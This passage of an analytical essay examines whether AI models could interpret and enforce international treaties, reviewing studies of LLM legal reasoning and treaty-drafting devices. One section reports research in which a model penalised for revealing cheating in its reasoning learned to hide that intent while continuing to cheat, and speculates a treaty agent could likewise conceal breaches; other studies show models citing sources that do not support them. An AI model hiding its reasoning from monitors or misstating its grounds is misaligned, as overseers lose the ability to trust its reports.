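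GPT-4o's reluctance to reverse convictions is more worrying. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so it could disagree with them, but Posner and Saran suspect that it favoured upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. An enforcer could similarly learn to favour finding breaches, or excusing them, from the mix of cases in its training data. The experiment is limited evidence about treaties, because the tribunal's statute is not a treaty but was adopted by the UN Security Council, and the prompt did not ask for the Vienna rules. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it to read together with the other papers.

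Posner and Saran's sequel, *Silicon Formalism* (accepted in October 2026), used a newer model, GPT-5, and an easier kind of question. It repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law governed a car accident. The researchers varied the accident's location, which party seemed more sympathetic, and whether the legal doctrine was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 made no errors, while the judges reached the legally correct result significantly less often.

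The experiment's design determined which result was correct, so the experiment shows that a 2025 model could apply known law to facts more reliably than experienced judges. Later models can presumably do so at least as well. This is encouraging for judging clear violations, such as the training run of 3×10^26 operations. At a branch point, however, the design could not supply a correct result to score answers against.

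One way around this is to grade the reasoning instead of the result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, with law students and other models as graders. Such grading comes closer to testing what an enforcer would have to do, but graders can reward reasoning because it reads well, and the exercise would then again be a test of persuasion.

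### The same answer under rewording

Purushothama and colleagues found that rephrasing a question about an insurance policy could change a model's answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found the same problem with whole legal disputes. They gave five open models the facts of thirty European human rights cases and asked whether Article 8, on private and family life, had been violated. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, 14 to 23 per cent of the verdicts changed. These models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

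GPT-4o sometimes gave different answers to identical wording. Posner and Saran repeated their hundred runs with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable, and 24 of the decisions changed. Given how often the model upheld convictions, two unrelated sets of runs would have differed in about 20 cases, so the seeds seem to have had no effect. GPT-4.1 tended to follow precedent at one randomness setting and to do the opposite at a slightly different one.

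Posner and Saran also kept the appeal the same and changed the task they gave GPT-4o:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide as an appeals judge | Precedent mattered and the defendant's character did not |
| Predict how 25 judges would vote | 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version |
| Decide as a judge, considering sympathy | Neither precedent nor character had a significant effect |
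| Assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar | Precedent mattered more, and so did character |
| Decide as a subject in a social science experiment | Much the same as deciding as a judge |

Posner and Saran think that the scholar's role made the model more like the human judges, because the defendant's character now affected its answers. But they report that the model was more likely to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the opposite of character's effect on the judges and looks more like instability than judgment.

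Governments could easily run into the same problem if they treated "Did this agent breach the treaty?", "Would most international lawyers find a breach?" and "Was the monitor right to report a breach?" as the same question. GPT-4o showed different patterns of decisions on tasks that differed in this way. Newer models may be more consistent, but the parties would have to test that on the exact tasks they meant to use.

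Replacing the model can also change the answer. In research at the legal software company Filevine, leading models gave opposite advice on the same contract question. Following that research, Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment. If an enforcer's developer replaced the model while a treaty was in force, the new one might interpret the same clause differently, even if each model were consistent in its own interpretations.

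### Describing a method and using it

Consistency is desirable only when a change to the prompt should not affect the answer. A model should give the same answer when a question is paraphrased, but its answer should be open to change when the relevant law changes or somebody tells it to use a different method of interpretation.

Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law to examine how they used a stated method. ChatGPT accurately explained that a customary rule requires both state practice and acceptance as law. It also correctly answered that the prohibition of torture is customary law and that a general ban on the death penalty is not.

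ChatGPT's answers got worse when Deeks and Hollis asked for evidence. It had named ten countries of the global South as supporting a rule that states are responsible for armed groups and other private actors under their control. For all ten, it linked to a single report on protecting lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those governments' positions. It also wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a very wide territorial sea, but when questioned, it replied that it had no evidence of an objection.

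Deeks and Hollis then asked ChatGPT how it reached its answers. It described the textbook method of examining state practice and legal acceptance. In a separate conversation, they asked for a more technical explanation, and it said that it predicted words from patterns in its training and was "not independently evaluating evidence". They treat the second reply as revealing how it worked. But ChatGPT could have produced both replies by imitation, the first from legal textbooks and the second from articles about language models. The missing sources are better evidence that it had not followed the textbook method.

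Those chatbots date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and a current model that can search official records should find real sources far more often. The finding about method does not depend on their weak research. A model can describe the correct procedure and reach an acceptable conclusion without following that procedure.

Posner and Saran found a similar gap in GPT-4o. They gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story in which five fictional judges, each with a different legal philosophy, consider whether trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. They asked it how the five would decide the war-crimes appeal of the sympathetic defendant when precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. The researchers then told it to decide the appeal itself, using each philosophy in turn,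 and it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, who is supposed to consider the social consequences of a ruling, it used those consequences to defend the same result.

Upholding the conviction was a reasonable decision under any of the philosophies. But GPT-4o's predictions implied that the philosophy should sometimes affect the decision, and in practice it affected only the explanation. An enforcer told to give more weight to a treaty's object and purpose might likewise write more about purpose and still reach the same answer.

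### Naming a rule and relying on it

Sadhu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. They kept the facts of each human rights case the same but asked about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment, instead of Article 8. The small models changed their verdicts in 31 to 59 per cent of cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 40 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the same facts can violate both articles or neither.

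Their test on confidentiality agreements is easier to interpret. For each model, they selected the twelve cases in which the correct answer under one contractual obligation differed from the correct answer under another. A model that applied the obligation in the question should have changed its answer every time, but the models did so in only 50 to 67 per cent of those cases. Across the full set of agreements, the models named the obligation in 70 to 100 per cent of their answers. Some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes, since the models answered only 58 to 77 per cent of the contract questions correctly, and twelve cases is a small number. Even so, a reader who saw the right obligation in a model's reasoning would have learned little about whether the answer depended on it.

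An auditor might check which kinds of argument an enforcer used, as well as its citations. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, asked four models to identify the interpretive methods in decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. These methods include arguments from a provision's wording and from its place in the wider legal system, which resemble the Vienna Convention's ordinary meaning and context. The models' average scores fell between 70 and 79 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed sentences and false alarms. Arguments from wording were usually the easiest to recognise, and arguments from the legal system usually the hardest. A model that audited an enforcer at this level would mislabel many sentences, and it would check only what the enforcer had written.

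### Why a reasoning trace can mislead

Some of what affects a model's verdict may never appear in its reasoning trace, because the model generates each word from long lists of numbers and the trace does not record those calculations. The model can also reach an answer early and then write reasons that fit. These problems limit the trace as evidence, even though it seems more reliable than an explanation written afterwards because the model produces it before the answer.

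In the human rights cases, Sadhu and colleagues decoded the models' internal states at the end of each sentence to try to find when the verdict settled. The relevant article always appeared in the trace before that point, so the reasoning appeared to move from the law to a conclusion. However, the article usually appeared in the opening sentence, which only restated the question. The researchers acknowledge that their method could not detect a verdict that settled before the end of the first sentence.

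Training can widen the gap between a model's reasoning trace and its behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. The experiment did not involve treaties, but a government could easily cause the same problem by penalising its treaty-following agent whenever a trace mentioned a possible breach. The agent might then learn to leave breaches out of its traces and commit them anyway.

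A reasoning trace is therefore better evidence of improper reasoning than of its absence. If an enforcer wrote that it preferred the broad meaning of "infiltrate" because the other government would complain more loudly, both parties should take that sentence seriously. They could infer much less from a trace that contained no such sentence.

### The same objection to human judges

Nobody can inspect a human judge's private reasoning either, and the war-crimes experiment suggests that judges' explanations can be inaccurate. The defendant's character affected the federal judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision. They cited precedent or the earlier case in 61 per cent of their explanations, although the precedent had no significant effect on their votes. GPT-4o cited it in 99 per cent of its explanations, and the precedent did affect its decisions. On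 this evidence, GPT-4o's explanations were more accurate than the judges', though only 31 judges took part.

When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, precedent stopped having a significant effect on its decisions, but the model still cited precedent in 89 per cent of its explanations. A reader could not have told from the explanations that the stated reasons no longer matched what influenced the decisions.

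In an April 2026 lecture, Posner accepted that the "official story" of human judging differs from how judges really decide. But he still saw the unreliability of a machine's explanations as an obstacle to replacing judges, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In cases close enough to go either way, he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

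Rival governments have a more practical reason to treat judges and AI models differently. The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges with different backgrounds, so their private motives may partly offset one another, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. Copies of a single model would share any hidden habit and apply it in every case.

On the other hand, engineers can check a model's explanation by rerunning the case, much as they could test the influence of the negotiating record. Suppose an enforcer rules that mapping the power grid was infiltration, and writes that the treaty's preamble was decisive. Engineers could run the case several hundred times with and without the preamble. If the enforcer found infiltration equally often both ways, its explanation would be wrong. But such tests would reveal only the influences the engineers thought to vary.

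## Treaty clauses that would make the rules easier to automate

The three states behind the invented compute clause could have avoided their dispute over training phases by adding one sentence on how to count them. States can also change how interpreters work, because the Vienna rules are only defaults. According to Ratner's *International Law Rules on Treaty Interpretation*, the parties may fix what a clause means, list the evidence that interpreters must consider or ignore, or set up their own process for interpretation. They can do this in the treaty or a later instrument.

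### The freedom to change the rules

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that states may also adopt special rules of interpretation, partly because Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. However, Article 31(4) would cover a definition of "infiltrate" but not an instruction to ignore preparatory work or to prefer the narrower reading in cases of doubt, because such instructions do not give any term a meaning.

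Their conclusion is still correct, because they also mention a better basis for it. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, are the few rules that no treaty can set aside, and the Vienna rules are not among them. States that can create an obligation by consent can also agree on how to interpret it, and that agreement displaces the general rule between them. Drafters should therefore write any special method into the treaty as a separate rule, and not rely on an argument about special meaning.

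The EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement of 2020 contains such a clause. Article 4 repeats the core of Article 31(1) and refers to the customary rules, including those codified in the Vienna Convention. The EU is not a party to the Convention, which covers only treaties between states. Article 4 also provides that neither side has to interpret the agreement in line with its domestic law, and that neither side's courts are bound by the other's interpretations. A programmer could easily implement both additions because they specify which authorities a machine need not follow.

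Clauses that copy the Vienna rules into a treaty do little about branch points, however, because they leave the same choices open. Ratner notes that courts may have to decide whether the earlier Withdrawal Agreement between Britain and the EU is part of the newer agreement's context. They may also have to decide whether a political declaration from 2018 is context or negotiating history.

### Definitions

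Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaties define terms such as "self-replication" and "steganographic communication" (hiding messages inside innocent-looking text), which have no settled meaning in ordinary usage or international law. A treaty could also set separate obligations for particular data centres or submarine cables, and include rules that apply only if a specified technology appears.

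When a treaty defines a term, its negotiators decide whose usage counts, so the enforcer does not have to. Agreeing on a definition takes them time and concessions.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a way to turn definitions into code. The parties state in plain words what they want a machine to enforce, a drafting tool proposes clauses from a library, and the parties approve the ones they accept. The machine applies only the approved clauses, so anyone can reproduce its verdict. But an approved clause binds the parties even if it doesn't match the natural-language clause beside it, so the machine will enforce any mistake in the translation into code. The approved clause is rather like another authentic text, written in code, that prevails over the others.

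The proposal leaves some obligations in natural language, such as an agent's duty to act within the spirit of its mandate or make a reasonable judgment. Measurable substitutes can be less accurate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when a treaty should relax a limit on the computing power used for training. An expiry date is easy to verify, but the date can arrive without AI having become any safer. The limit has a similar weakness, because better data and algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power. Companies with money at stake would also try to meet the condition for relaxing the limit regardless of its purpose.

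One of Finke's options is to let a council of experts judge when the risk has fallen far enough. This would probably track the danger better than a date would. But governments might disagree with the council about the risk, and Finke expects some to resist joining a treaty that gave it so much power.

### The case against precision

Precise wording may also fail when technology changes. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, distinguishes vague words from general ones. A vague word such as "large" has no clear boundary, so each government can choose its own. A general word such as "vehicle" covers a broad class, and most people will agree that a newly invented vehicle belongs to it. Canfil argues that general wording helps lawyers agree that an old treaty covers a new technology, while a specific list leaves the technology out.

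He tested this with 450 law students and lawyers, recruited through American law schools for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They advised on whether a new satellite counted towards a country's quota under an imaginary treaty. Canfil varied three things:

- The satellite had either a familiar orbit or an unusual one that never exactly repeated.
- The treaty used either specific terms, such as "planetary barycenter" (a centre of mass), or broader ones, such as "gravitational centerpoint".
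- The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and was eager to use it.

With the specific wording, participants readily restricted the familiar satellite but tended to permit the unusual one. The estimated effect was nearly five points on a seven-point scale. With the broader wording, they tended to restrict both. Participants advising the eager government did not reach significantly different conclusions, but they wrote more about the government's credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text.

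This is good evidence that a narrow definition can fail to cover a new technology, but it comes from one scenario, and Canfil designed the unusual orbit to fall outside the specific wording. To make the test harder, he also made the broader version of the treaty vaguer in two of the four provisions he altered, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of general words. His main results are averages, and a moderately restrictive average could hide much disagreement between individual lawyers. An enforcer's designers would want to know how often two lawyers with the same text reached the same answer.

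Canfil supports the experiment with two treaties on chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, about 350 words long, bans the use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and analogous materials in war. When American forces used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, many governments objected that the Protocol covered them. A 1969 review for President Nixon found that the balance of opinion probably favoured that reading. President Ford later renounced the use of tear gas in war, and the United States joined the Protocol.

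Governments agreed less than this account suggests. In 1970, Britain announced that the Protocol did not cover CS, one of the main gases in dispute. Ford's order renounced tear gas "as a matter of national policy" and made exceptions for saving lives, so it did not concede that the Protocol banned tear gas.

Canfil contrasts the Protocol with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which is about 200 pages long and lists chemicals by their structure. The lists did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Canfil writes that after the 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, other states could not find Russia in breach of the Convention. An amendment adding novichok agents to the lists took effect in June 2020. That August, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that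 was still unlisted.

But Article II of the Convention covers any toxic chemical, whether or not it is on those lists, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and attempted murder is not one. In March 2018 Britain, France, Germany and the United States called any such use by a party a "clear violation" of the Convention. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors monitor, so the amendment closed a gap in monitoring rather than in the ban.

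The Convention combines a general ban with specific lists, which makes it a useful model for drafters but a poor example of a treaty that failed for lack of general wording. The grid treaty could likewise ban "any operation that prepares or carries out an attack on a power grid" and list techniques that always count. An enforcer could act alone on the listed techniques and refer any others to the two governments. Such a ban might be hard to negotiate. Canfil expects states confident of their technological lead to prefer wording that may not cover new inventions.

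### A closed and authenticated record

A treaty can also limit the material an interpreter may use. The Withdrawal Agreement requires interpreters to read its references to EU law in conformity with judgments that the EU's Court of Justice gave before the transition period ended on 31 December 2020. A machine could download those judgments, and the binding set would never grow, although British authorities must also have "due regard" to later ones.

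The same agreement's protocol on Northern Ireland has no such list. It repeatedly mentions the 1998 peace agreement, to which the EU is not a party. Ratner thinks courts may have to decide whether that agreement is nonetheless a relevant and applicable rule under Article 31(3)(c). The drafters could have settled this by naming the outside agreements that interpreters must consider.

Negotiating records need similar treatment. In *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002), an American timber company was suing Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The arbitrators asked twice whether any preparatory work existed on a disputed article, and Canada's lawyers assured them both times that there was none. Drafts released in 2004 show that some existed. If a treaty required each party to deposit its drafts at signature, under seal if necessary, an enforcer would not have to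 rely on such assurances.

With a closed record, the parties list the materials the enforcer may use. Like a register of later practice, the list can exclude genuine evidence, and it also excludes law made after the parties closed it. The enforcer still has to decide what the listed materials prove. For example, a complete set of drafts would not show why a government withdrew the word "cumulative".

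### Weights and presumptions

Parties could also decide in advance what happens when the text supports one reading and the purpose another. They could rank the two, for example with a rule that purpose can never override the text. A presumption is even easier to apply, and the parties might agree that conduct is lawful unless the treaty clearly prohibits it. Numerical weights, such as 60 per cent for the text and 40 per cent for the purpose, are harder to apply than either because somebody would still have to score how strongly each supported a reading.

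*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* gives some idea of how much stating an interpretive method helps. In its experiment, language models applied written rules with either no interpretive instruction or one of several strategies. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same. For one rule, entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the models assumed that anything the text did not mention was excluded. For another, it was 0.56 without an instruction and between 0.50 and 0.57 under the six strategies with published figures. For two of the five rules, at least one strategy produced more disagreement than no instruction. Treaty drafters would therefore need to test a presumption on the clauses it was meant to govern. Even if disagreement fell, the models might not have adopted the reading the parties wanted.

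A presumption visibly favours some parties over others, which makes it hard to negotiate. In the grid dispute, a government that sees more risk than benefit in mapping would concede the case by accepting the presumption. The enforcer would still have to decide whether there was enough doubt to apply it. This judgment is narrower than weighing text against purpose, but it needs a threshold, as does the test for ambiguity in Article 32.

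Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could tell agents to look mainly at how other treaty-following agents have applied it. This would probably make their readings converge, but it would be circular in the same way as counting the agents' own decisions as practice.

### Binding joint interpretations

Drafters can leave some questions open if the parties have a quick way to answer them later. NAFTA gave this task to its Free Trade Commission, made up of cabinet-level representatives of Canada, Mexico and the United States. Under Article 1131(2), the Commission's interpretations bound the tribunals that heard investors' claims.

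NAFTA's Article 1105 promised investors treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 the Pope & Talbot tribunal held that fair and equitable treatment was an independent promise, not limited by what international law already required, and that Canada had broken it. On 31 July, before the tribunal decided on damages, the three governments declared in the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001) that the article required no more than the minimum standard in customary international law.

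The company argued that the Commission's interpretation was a disguised amendment, because it in effect inserted the word "customary" before "international law". NAFTA had a separate procedure for amendments, which needed approval under each country's own law. Canada replied that the tribunal had no power to question anything the Commission called an interpretation. The arbitrators disagreed and said they had a duty to decide whether it really was an interpretation. They also asked whether Canada, as both a defendant and a member of the Commission, was judging its own case.

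The tribunal wrote that it would have called the Notes an amendment if it had needed to choose, but it decided the case without choosing because it found that Canada's conduct fell below even the customary standard. The company had claimed $500 million and received $527,000, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. Another tribunal, in *ADF v. United States* (2003), accepted the Notes as the best evidence of the parties' intent. Brower, in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA*, sides with the company and complains that few people on either side had supported their view with detailed analysis.

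An AI enforcer could face the same question. Suppose both governments told it that "infiltrate" now included translating engineering textbooks. Refusing would overrule the states that created it, but obeying would let two ministries rewrite a treaty their parliaments had approved. The treaty could avoid this by making signed joint interpretations binding on the enforcer and leaving any challenge to national courts. It should also state whether an interpretation applies to past conduct. NAFTA's text was open to argument on that point, and IISD (2001) thought the Notes bound future tribunals but only "arguably" existing ones.

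A joint interpretation can close any kind of branch point, and the governments make the judgment themselves, but all of them have to agree. The NAFTA governments shared an interest in limiting what they owed to investors. In the grid dispute, the two governments want opposite answers, so neither has a reason to sign. Joint interpretations therefore work best when the parties want the same result, but an enforcer will usually need help when they don't.

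Maas and Olasunkanmi's alternative is a standing tribunal of human judges whose rulings would guide the agents. The tribunal could decide a question without the parties' agreement, but Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that some parties might withdraw if it strayed too far from what they wanted.

### Agreed test cases

Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that such a tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before similar ones arose. The parties could do this themselves by negotiating a few hundred short scenarios, agreeing on an answer to each, and annexing them to the treaty. This would fit the Vienna rules, since Article 31(2) includes annexes in the text that interpreters must read.

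Two existing texts are partial precedents. The OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty includes worked examples of when an anti-abuse rule applies. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union attached an agreed statement to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. But in 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems, and the Soviet government rejected that reading. A detailed scenario with a yes or no answer would have left less to argue about than a statement of principle.

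Test cases let governments agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. One government might think that mapping a grid is unlawful because of the word "infiltrate", and another because of the preamble. If they had already agreed on the case, the enforcer would not have to choose between those reasons. For a new case, it would have to decide which agreed case was most similar, and interpreters could still disagree about that.

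Engineers could use the bank to test an enforcer as well as to instruct it. Suppose the parties agreed on 200 cases and kept 50 secret for testing. An enforcer that answered all 50 correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That figure would apply only to cases similar to those in the bank, and a government's agents might look for conduct that none of the cases resembled.

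The results would also apply only to the model tested. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses for contracts, which would specify the model, prompt and other settings to use in a dispute. They think a reference to a model without a version number should include its successors, so parties who want to keep the version they tested would have to specify it. Parties who name several models also need a rule for ties. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority from a panel of models, eight of the 119 contracts they tried got no answer. The models' errors were strongly correlated, so adding more models provided little independent checking.

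Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to run a draft through the chosen model before signing, to see how it would fill the gaps. In their main experiment, they hid a negotiated term from real contracts and asked models and experienced lawyers to predict it. The models were right 88 per cent of the time and the lawyers 59 per cent, but the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Rival governments writing one of the first treaties on AI agents would have few standard terms to follow, so the models' accuracy would probably be closer to 60 per cent than to 88.

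A government that disliked the model's prediction might also say nothing, because raising the point could endanger the whole agreement. An enforcer that later applied the prediction would impose a reading that one party had never accepted. Test cases avoid this because both governments must approve each answer. But they take much longer to negotiate, partly because a detailed scenario could reveal secrets.

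It would be more useful for negotiators to include the cases they could not agree on, marked as unresolved, than to leave them out, as they would be tempted to do. The enforcer would then refer any similar case to the two governments. The bank for the grid treaty would probably have agreed answers for the translated textbook and the stolen password, and list mapping from outside as unresolved.
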